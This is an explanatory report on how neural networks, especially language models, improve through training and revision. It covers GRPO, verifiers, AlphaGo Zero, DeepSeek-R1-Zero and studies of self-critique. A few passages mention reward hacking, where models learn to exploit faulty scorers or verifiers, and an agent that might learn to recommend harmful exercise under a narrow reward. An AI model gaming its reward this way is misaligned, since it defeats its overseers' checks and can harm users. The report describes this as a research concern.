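# The role of curated data, reward design and engineering in neural network self-correction

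## What it means for a neural network to correct itself

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts the weights at small random values and changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors, which is why people often describe networks as correcting themselves. That description is accurate but incomplete, because people have to decide what counts as an error, choose the examples the network trains on, and keep the training stable enough to finish. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement to credit to the network and how much to what people supplied. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which are networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

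### Three processes with one name

The oldest process called self-correction is learning from a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from a target. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Revision happens after training, when a model is answering a question. The model writes a draft, gets feedback on it (its own criticism, or an error message from a tool such as a code interpreter) and writes a new version. Revision doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that fixes a mistake in one conversation can make it again in the next.

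Self-training changes the weights using material the model itself produced. The model generates many answers, a filter or score separates the good ones from the bad, and training makes the good ones more likely.

Surveys define self-correction differently. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use the term only for revision, with or without outside tools. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, also include correction during training, such as self-training on filtered outputs. Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which models merely prompted to criticise their own answers succeeded in correcting them on general tasks. This finding covers research on revision up to the middle of 2024 and does not settle whether self-training works. One paper's claim that "models cannot self-correct"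 may therefore be compatible with another's that "models improve themselves". Some papers qualify the term. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), for example, uses "intrinsic self-correction" for the strictest kind of revision, where the model writes its own critique without a label or checker to go by.

The word "self" is also used loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows teacher models, separate graders and other outside components. By that definition, a model is still improving itself when a stronger model grades all its answers. Self-training in a strictly closed loop, where every label, score and piece of feedback comes from the model being trained, is much rarer. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes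 that every variety it covers depends on how reliable the improvement signal is, whether that signal comes from a proof checker, a program's output or a model acting as judge.

### An error needs a target

The standard method for learning from a loss goes back to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. For each example they compare the network's actual output y with a desired output d, and add up the squared differences:

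E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

They then work out, for each weight, how much E would change if that weight rose slightly. Together, these values form the gradient. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers E, and the cycle repeats. *Neural Networks* (Sanderson and Pullen, 2017), a lesson for general readers, compares this process to walking downhill.

A network with a single weight illustrates the arithmetic of correction. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 2 × 3 = 6. If the desired output is 9, the error is ½(6 − 9)² = 4.5 and the gradient is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9, so a larger weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.45 to 2.45, the output becomes 7.35, and the error falls to about 1.4. If the desired output were 3 instead, the gradient would be +9 and the weight would fall to 1.55, so the target determines the direction of the correction.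 Too large a step can increase the error. With the original target of 9 and a step size of 0.3, the first correction would raise the weight to 4.7 and the output to 14.1, nearly tripling the error.

A neural network can do more than copy what it is given. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right. When the researchers inspected the weights, they found one internal unit that mostly separated English from Italian people, another that tracked generation and another that tracked the branch of the family. The input had a separate unit for each person and made none of this explicit, so the concept of a generation came from the training. However, the researchers had drawn the two trees with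 exactly the same shape, and the network relied on that shared structure to get the missing facts right.

Modern language models have far more weights, but their errors are still measured against a target. Most of the methods in this report use one of four kinds: the next word of a text that somebody chose, an answer key, people's preferences, or the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings of answers as the score. *TTRL* (2025) trains a model on questions without known answers. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the provisional key, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. If five of eight attempts arrive at 12 and three at 15, training makes 12 more likely, even when the correct answer is 15. *TRUER* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of the approach, because rewarding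 a wrong consensus may strengthen the mistakes that the model already makes.

### What people choose at each stage of training

Language models go through several rounds of training, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. Most companies disclose little about these rounds, but two reports disclose more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the open models of the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models, the largest with about 375 billion weights.

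Pretraining comes first and takes up most of the computing. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The objective is to make the actual next token as probable as possible (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3 if the model gave the actual token a one in ten chance and about 0.7 if it gave one in two. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token, but people do choose which text to use. For Olmo 3, which used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, converted a large collection of academic PDFs to plain text, and repeated material that scored well for quality. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its developers drew on roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic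 text and chose the mixture by using small experiments to predict how a full-sized model would score on benchmarks. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

Mid-training continues with the same next-token objective on more selective data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The amount of data also varies widely, with 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and about 1.9 trillion for K2-Horizon. At this stage, developers begin to target particular abilities. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, and the K2 Team added records of AI agents carrying out tasks. A model can therefore have read many worked solutions before the training meant to make it reason begins,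 which makes it harder to tell where a later improvement came from.

In supervised fine-tuning, the target is a complete example answer, and the loss applies to its tokens. People choose the questions and decide which person or model writes the answers. Olmo 3's training then adds preference tuning, which pushes the model towards the better of two answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output instead of learning from an example answer. The output is given a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People still choose the problems and the scoring, sometimes in fine detail. For one set of factual questions in *K2-Horizon*, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for declining to answer. The choice of 0.25 means that guessing has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is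 above one in four.

The order of training stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team trained five specialised copies of its largest model with reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations to fill gaps found in testing.

### Learning from a group of attempts

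Reinforcement learning needs a rule for turning rewards into changes of the weights. A common one for tasks with checkable answers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to do mathematics. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do on a problem. GRPO saves that expense by having the model attempt the same problem several times and comparing each attempt with the average of its group:

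weight of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Right attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones. If only one attempt had succeeded, its weight would have been about +2.65, because a rarer success is further above the average.

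In its basic form, the rule gives every token of an attempt the same weight, so a faulty step in an attempt that happened to reach the right answer gets the same +1.73 as the correct steps.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the update is zero, so the model learns nothing even from eight wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is therefore largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when they all have the same result. The paper also estimates that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, the update would be zero for 44% of groups of eight.

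How much the model learns from its errors therefore depends on which problems it gets and how many times it attempts each one. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, then by Bay and Yearick's formula about 66% of groups of eight attempts will have no mix of right and wrong answers. With 32 attempts per group, this falls to about 19%, and with 128 to roughly one in 700. The K2 Team used between 8 and 128 attempts, depending on the subject, and discarded groups whose rewards were all the same. For its reasoning tasks, it also ran the model eight times on every candidate problem beforehand and removed those the model solved seven or eight times, along with problems whose answer key was wrong.

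### Who marks the answers, and who writes them

GRPO takes its rewards from a separate verifier, which checks whether an output is right or wrong. The verifier can be an answer key, a program that runs tests on code, a person, or another model. Training with rewards from such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the verifier is wrong or easy to fool, training will favour whatever outputs it accepts, a problem known as reward hacking.

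An outside check is a verifier whose verdict does not come from the model being trained. *K2-Horizon* uses fixed rules to grade the coding and logic problems, and a separate language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade many of the answers in mathematics and science. Both are outside checks, although GPT-OSS-120B can make mistakes. The majority vote in *TTRL* is also a verifier, but it is not an outside check because all the votes come from the model being trained.

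Training methods also differ in where the answers come from. Training is on-policy if it uses outputs that the current version of the model has just produced, and off-policy if the outputs come from elsewhere, such as human experts, stronger models or older versions of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that off-policy examples can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce unaided, while on-policy training works on the situations that the model's own outputs lead to, including its characteristic mistakes. The distinction is a little less strict in practice. For its longest tasks, the K2 Team accepted attempts that were up to five model updates old, to avoid leaving machines idle.

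*DeepSeekMath* reports a small experiment comparing two ways to train a model on its own correct solutions. One used solutions from the initial model, and the other used solutions from the current model as it changed during training. The two did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later. This suggests that fresh attempts, which only the current model can supply, have some value. Both methods kept only solutions that matched the known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how either would have done without an answer key.

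The same paper describes fine-tuning, GRPO and several other training methods with a single formula that has three components: the source of the data, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns the two into weight changes. Fine-tuning gives every example answer a weight of 1, whereas GRPO assigns +1.73 or −0.58. People normally design the data, reward and algorithm, and do a good deal of further engineering to keep the run stable. The network contributes its attempts and whatever it learns internally, such as the concept of generations in the family-tree network.

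In the example of the eight attempts, the model wrote the two correct solutions but not the problem or the answer key, and it could produce those solutions only because of the text it had trained on earlier. To study how much of the improvement comes from the network and how much from what it was given, researchers can remove the answer key, swap the data, change the reward or alter the algorithm, and then measure how much of the improvement remains.

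## Three views of what does the correcting

Researchers give three broad explanations for a network's improvement. The experience view is that it comes from trial and error at large scale. The design view is that it comes from the choices people make about data, rewards and training systems. The pretraining view, which applies mainly to language models, is that the abilities were already in the base model and later training only brings them out. Many researchers accept parts of more than one view, and people on different sides often cite the same experiment.

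### Experience and scale

The best-known statement of the experience view is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and a method that could use more computing power won. Sutton argues that this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed.

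Sutton's essay recommends that people build in "meta-methods", general procedures for search and learning, and leave the discoveries to the machine. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which lets a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears in an image. His evidence is a set of historical cases in which many things changed at once, so it shows a trend but doesn't measure how much any one factor contributed.

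AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, provides more direct evidence. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned without any records of human games. It started in 2017 with random weights and played against itself. For each position, the network produced a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then used the network to run 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, returning more often to moves that looked promising. The share of visits each move received gave a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favoured stronger moves than the network did on its own. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner, z. Training adjusted the weights to reduce this loss:

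loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term corrects the forecast. If the network forecast 0.4 for a player who then lost, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% and 1,200 of the search's 1,600 visits went to it, the target for that move would be 75%. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better targets.

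After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate moves from human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of self-play training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same learning algorithm but had started from human games and used hand-designed features.

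The program also rediscovered standard corner sequences that nobody had shown it, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned about "ladders" only late in training, though human beginners meet this capturing pattern early. So in Go, at least, superhuman play did not require human examples, and a program that only imitated them did worse.

Go is a closed game with a definite winner, and for several years it was unclear whether the same approach would work for a language model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that it could. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions (an approach called zero RL). The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. It did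 not measure the quality of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more when reconsidering a step. Guo and colleagues had skipped the worked solutions on purpose. They suspected that human-written solutions would restrict what the model tried, because these often leave out the checking and reflection that go into finding an answer.

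At about step 8,200, the researchers intervened in the run by doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The model had learned to use long answers, but within a limit the researchers set.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a general forecast from these results. They argue that a model trained to imitate people, or to please human raters, can't go far beyond them, because raters won't reward a good strategy they fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, based on the measured consequences of an action. A health assistant, for example, would learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs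 by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also identify the main gap in their case, which is that earlier self-taught systems did well in simulators with a single, precisely defined reward but did not extend to open-ended real-world problems. They expect language-based agents to close this gap, but their essay offers no experiment that isolates the effect of real-world experience. In later work on mathematics, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a zero RL run on a trillion-weight model as a confirmation of Sutton's lesson.

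### What people supplied

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the case for the design view soon after AlphaGo Zero appeared. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the claim that the program started from a blank slate. He describes the abilities of any system, biological or artificial, as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in much more, including the tree search, the rules, the structure of the board, and convolutional layers suited to patterns that recur in different places. They also added a method that uses the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't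 change its value. Marcus concludes that AlphaGo Zero shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

Silver and colleagues had listed the knowledge of Go they built in, and most of it matches Marcus's list. The most valuable item may be perfect knowledge of the rules. The program could work out exactly what position would follow any sequence of moves, so it had a flawless simulator to practise in. Few real tasks come with one. A doctor, for example, can't run 1,600 accurate simulations of a patient before choosing a treatment.

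The paper's Elo ratings help show how large these contributions are. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. Without search during play, the same network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The gap between AlphaGo Zero's two ratings understates the role of search, because the network had learned its moves from search results.

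Silver and colleagues also trained networks of different designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 points. Using one network for both moves and forecasts, instead of two, added roughly another 600. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Because every network learned from the same games, the differences came from people's design choices.

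Marcus's comparison with DeepMind's earlier Atari system is weaker. That system learned video games from screen pixels and the score, without being given the rules or using tree search. Marcus thinks it would have failed at Go and that AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because of its extra structure. This is plausible, but he had no published test to cite, and he says the argument for adding structure is less secure than the argument that AlphaGo Zero already had some.

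The reasoning questions that Guo and colleagues describe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero include 26,000 in mathematics, with reference answers, and 17,000 programming-competition problems, with tests for the code. They left out mathematical proofs because proofs were hard to check. They also did not use a neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during long training runs. These decisions determined which mistakes could lead to a useful correction.

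To train DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. Another model produced more text in that style, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. A model's habit of writing "I should check this" may therefore come from its training examples, so the wording of its reasoning is poor evidence of self-discovery.

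The design view has a more theoretical argument too. In a closed loop, with no outside check, nothing new comes in about what is true. Let T be the true answers to a fixed set of questions, W the model's weights, and L the labels that the model produces for itself. If the labels depend on the truth only through the weights, a standard result of information theory called the data-processing inequality gives

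I(T; L) ≤ I(T; W)

where I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The labels can't contain more information about the true answers than the weights already did. A model that has only ever read that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't find out about Canberra by asking itself again.

A closed loop can still raise accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and spreads its other answers among several wrong ones, training on its most common answer could bring it close to 100%. That would make its existing knowledge more reliable without adding to it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards drawn from the model itself always work by strengthening preferences it already has.

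The inequality also doesn't account for the value of computation. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so in a sense a program that has the rules already has all the information it needs. AlphaGo Zero still had to play millions of games to learn to play well. Similarly, a mathematician who knows the axioms still has to work out the proof of a theorem. The argument is therefore strongest for facts about the world, which thinking alone cannot supply, and weaker for subjects where the answer follows from what the model already knows.

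Supporters of the experience view largely agree with the design view about closed loops. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without contact with the real world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". The two views differ mainly on whether to credit the outside check to the environment that provides it or to the people who built that environment and turned its output into a reward. For example, the check came from the rules of Go for AlphaGo Zero and from a proof checker for AlphaProof.

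### Are the supplies small and general?

Supporters of the experience view can accept Marcus's whole list and reply that its items are few, easy to supply and useful for many tasks. Their best example is AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, which learned chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go with the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes that method as a fully generic algorithm, though AlphaZero still received the rules of each game. A later DeepMind system, MuZero, learned its own model of how a game works and planned with that, without having the rules as a simulator. Real rules still decided who won the games it practised on.

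These systems show that some items on the list were replaceable. Marcus answers that we can learn little about other tasks from success at chess, shogi and Go, because all three are two-player games in which both sides see everything and chance plays no part. He expected other problems to need different built-in structure, such as tools for handling grammar or other people's intentions. The success of language models counts against his prediction about grammar. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a general-purpose network with no grammar rules written into it, though it learned from an enormous amount of human text, which no Go program needed.

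The size of the human contribution is harder to judge, because the ratio of human to machine data doesn't measure how much each contributed. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human one it started with, and Silver and Sutton suggest more generally that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". In their example, a user asks for help getting fitter, and a reward function combines the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's occasional feedback corrects the combination if it produces bad advice. This human input is small in volume, but what the agent learns depends on it. If the function counted only steps, the agent could learn to recommend exhausting walks.

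### Already there after pretraining

The pretraining view grew out of work on turning language models into helpful assistants. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its success led them to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis. As quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". On this account, later training mostly teaches the model which style and format to use with people.

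LIMA was about conversation, but the same idea could explain DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues write that this text exposed it to a significant volume of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore have learned to recheck calculations during pretraining, in which case reinforcement learning only made it do so more often. Guo and colleagues similarly write that pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning then identified and strengthened the good ones.

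The arithmetic of GRPO supports this explanation up to a point, since the model learns nothing about how to solve a problem from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 93% chance of including at least one success. That chance stays at zero for a problem it never solves, however long training continues, so this kind of reinforcement learning needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

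Training may still create new abilities. Practice on easier problems changes a model's weights, which may let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers study this by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training.

Self-training does not always depend on pretraining, since AlphaGo Zero began with random weights. This works in Go because one side wins every game, so even random play produces a usable signal. A language model with random weights would write gibberish that almost never contained the answer to an AIME problem. Pretraining may matter so much for language models because it gets them to the point where some attempts earn more reward than others.

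In *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) defends a recent version of the pretraining view, arguing that later training cannot bring out abilities that pretraining never provided. Yang moves self-improvement into pretraining by having a model generate additional training text from a fixed collection of human text, without learning from an existing assistant model. If this works at scale, it could change the limit set by pretraining.

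The original hypothesis is vague because Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Critics, including Nathan Lambert in 2025, took it to imply that performance should stop improving after a little fine-tuning. They judged the hypothesis incomplete because performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a more precise definition, based on the length of the shortest program that can reach a given level of performance on a task when it can use the model. A short program means that the model already contains most of what the task requires.

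The researchers applied this measure to two open models, SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, at random initialisation, after pretraining and after later training. They found that much shorter programs were enough to get the same strong performance from the fully trained models. On this definition, an ability can be present in a base model but hard to use, and later training achieves something real by making it easy to use. Both sides could therefore be right about the same model, since one is asking whether an ability is present and the other how much work it takes to use it.

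Even if a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, it is still unclear how to divide the credit between the people who wrote and chose most of the text and the network that learned the skills from it.

### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly in their predictions about what happens when researchers change one part of the training. Several of the predictions below are inferences from supporters' arguments that the supporters have not stated themselves.

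| Question | Experience view | Design view | Pretraining view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model find its own errors? | Yes, increasingly, as it learns from the consequences of its actions | Only reliably with a tool, an answer key or training designed for the purpose | Yes, where pretraining taught it to recognise the error |
| Do closed loops work? | Not for long without contact with an environment | They stall or reinforce mistakes, because no new information comes in | They make existing abilities more reliable, then stop helping |
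| Does later training add new abilities? | Yes, given enough experience and computing power | Yes, where people provide suitable problems and checks | Rarely; it makes existing abilities easier to use |
| How much does the choice of data matter? | Human examples matter early on, then less and less | A great deal at every stage | Mostly in pretraining; small sets are enough afterwards |
| How much does the reward matter? | Simple signals from the environment are enough | Details decide what the model learns, and models exploit flaws | Even a rough reward can bring out an ability that is already there |
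| How much does engineering matter? | Special techniques lose their value as scale increases | Removing them causes large losses or failed runs | More in pretraining than in later training |
| Can AI take over the human part? | Largely, since search and learning can also discover better methods | Partly; people still have to supply goals and trustworthy checks | Only if AI can improve pretraining as well |

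## Whether a model can find and fix errors in its own answers

The simplest test of what a model can correct by itself is to prompt it to check its answer and change it if necessary, without an answer key or tools. Any gain in accuracy must then come from abilities the model already had and the extra computation it uses on the second attempt.

### Early claims and hidden help

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model criticises its draft, rewrites it and repeats the cycle. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model writes a short reflection on a failed attempt and keeps it for the next attempt. Both papers reported gains. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which found that without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their answers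 on reasoning tasks and sometimes made them worse.

Kamoi and colleagues traced much of this conflict to how researchers had set up their experiments. Some of the gains depended on an answer key, which someone using a model on a new question doesn't have. Reflexion produced its feedback by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Another method, RCI, revised an answer only if the key showed it was wrong, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

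Other gains depended on a poor first attempt. In some Self-Refine experiments, the prompt for the first draft contained examples with wrong labels, while the prompt for the revision had proper instructions. In some studies of harmful text, only the revision prompt included an instruction to be harmless. In these setups, the second draft can be better than the first even if the model cannot recognise a mistake.

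Kamoi and colleagues accepted a few exceptions, all tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to write a sentence containing five given words can look for each word in turn, and a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. On most other tasks, they concluded, models could improve an answer when they had reliable feedback but couldn't reliably produce that feedback themselves.

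### When a second look pays

A second look can fix a wrong answer, but it can also break a right one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the two separately. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the formula that connects them to accuracy:

net gain = share wrong × fix rate − share right × break rate

The fix rate is the proportion of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate is the proportion of right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a model has a fix rate of 15% and a break rate of 10%. If it gets 60% of questions right at first, revision fixes 6% of all its answers (0.40 × 15%) and breaks 6% (0.60 × 10%), so its accuracy stays the same. If it gets 90% right at first, revision fixes 1.5% and breaks 9%, so its accuracy falls by 7.5 percentage points. With the same fix and break rates, a model that starts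 with higher accuracy does worse from revision because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break.

Revision helps only while accuracy is below fix rate / (fix rate + break rate), which is 60% in this example. If both rates stay constant from round to round, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, repeated revision moves accuracy towards that same figure wherever it starts. The 90% model would fall to 82.5% after one round and about 77% after two, while a model that started at 30% would slowly climb towards 60%.

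*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) asked models to judge their own solutions over several rounds of correction. Their verdicts were 70–87% accurate overall. As the rounds went on, the models caught more of their wrong answers but became worse at recognising the right answers still in the correction loop. Even so, revision in this system fixed more answers than it broke.

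Zhang measured how often 29 open models corrected their wrong answers and how often they made right answers wrong. The tests used three benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and questions about cause and effect (Corr2Cause). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Results from two Meta models show why a single average would mislead. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it had few right answers to lose. The larger model made 5.4% of its right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

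The smaller model's gain may reflect a poor first prompt. Only 17.4% of its first answers were correct, which is low for school arithmetic, so the model may have been capable of more than that prompt drew out.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed the models harder to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

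Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found much better results on a task that is hard to solve but easy to check. In a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding suitable values can take a long search, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the clauses one by one. On 234 of these problems, revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

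Results were more mixed on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE, a set of expert-level questions. Stav and colleagues report fixes and breaks as shares of all questions. Dividing them by the number of answers that were wrong or right at first gives rates comparable with Zhang's:

| Model and task | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
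| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | +14.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE (Stav and colleagues) | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to the BBEH questions, it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. It also corrected a fifth of its many wrong answers, so its accuracy barely changed. Across 23 types of BBEH task, the average gain from revision was larger on tasks whose answers were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. The ratings of how easy each task was to check are approximate because they came from two other language models.

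Some of the gains on BBEH may come from the kind of uneven prompting that Kamoi and colleagues criticised. On questions without multiple-choice options, the study first prompted the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", then to write a careful critique. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0% on those questions, and part of that rise could come simply from being able to write out its reasoning. The study also didn't compare revision with other uses of the same amount of computing, such as taking a majority vote over several fresh answers.

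### Finding an error and repairing it

Revision can fail because the model doesn't detect the error, can't locate it or can't correct it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tried to separate these steps using three older models, each of which attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li then took only the wrong solutions and asked the model that wrote each one whether it was correct, where the first error was, and what the right solution should be.

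GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its wrong solutions but repaired only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10.1% but repaired 29.1%. A model can evidently repair an answer without first detecting the error, because a request to check the work also makes it solve the problem again. Some apparent self-correction may therefore be a second attempt that happened to succeed.

Li's results for error location are less clear. When the models were given their own guesses about where the error was, the repair rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li concludes that such hints hurt all three models, but in the paper's results the third, DeepSeek-Chat, improved from 5 repairs out of 30 to 8.

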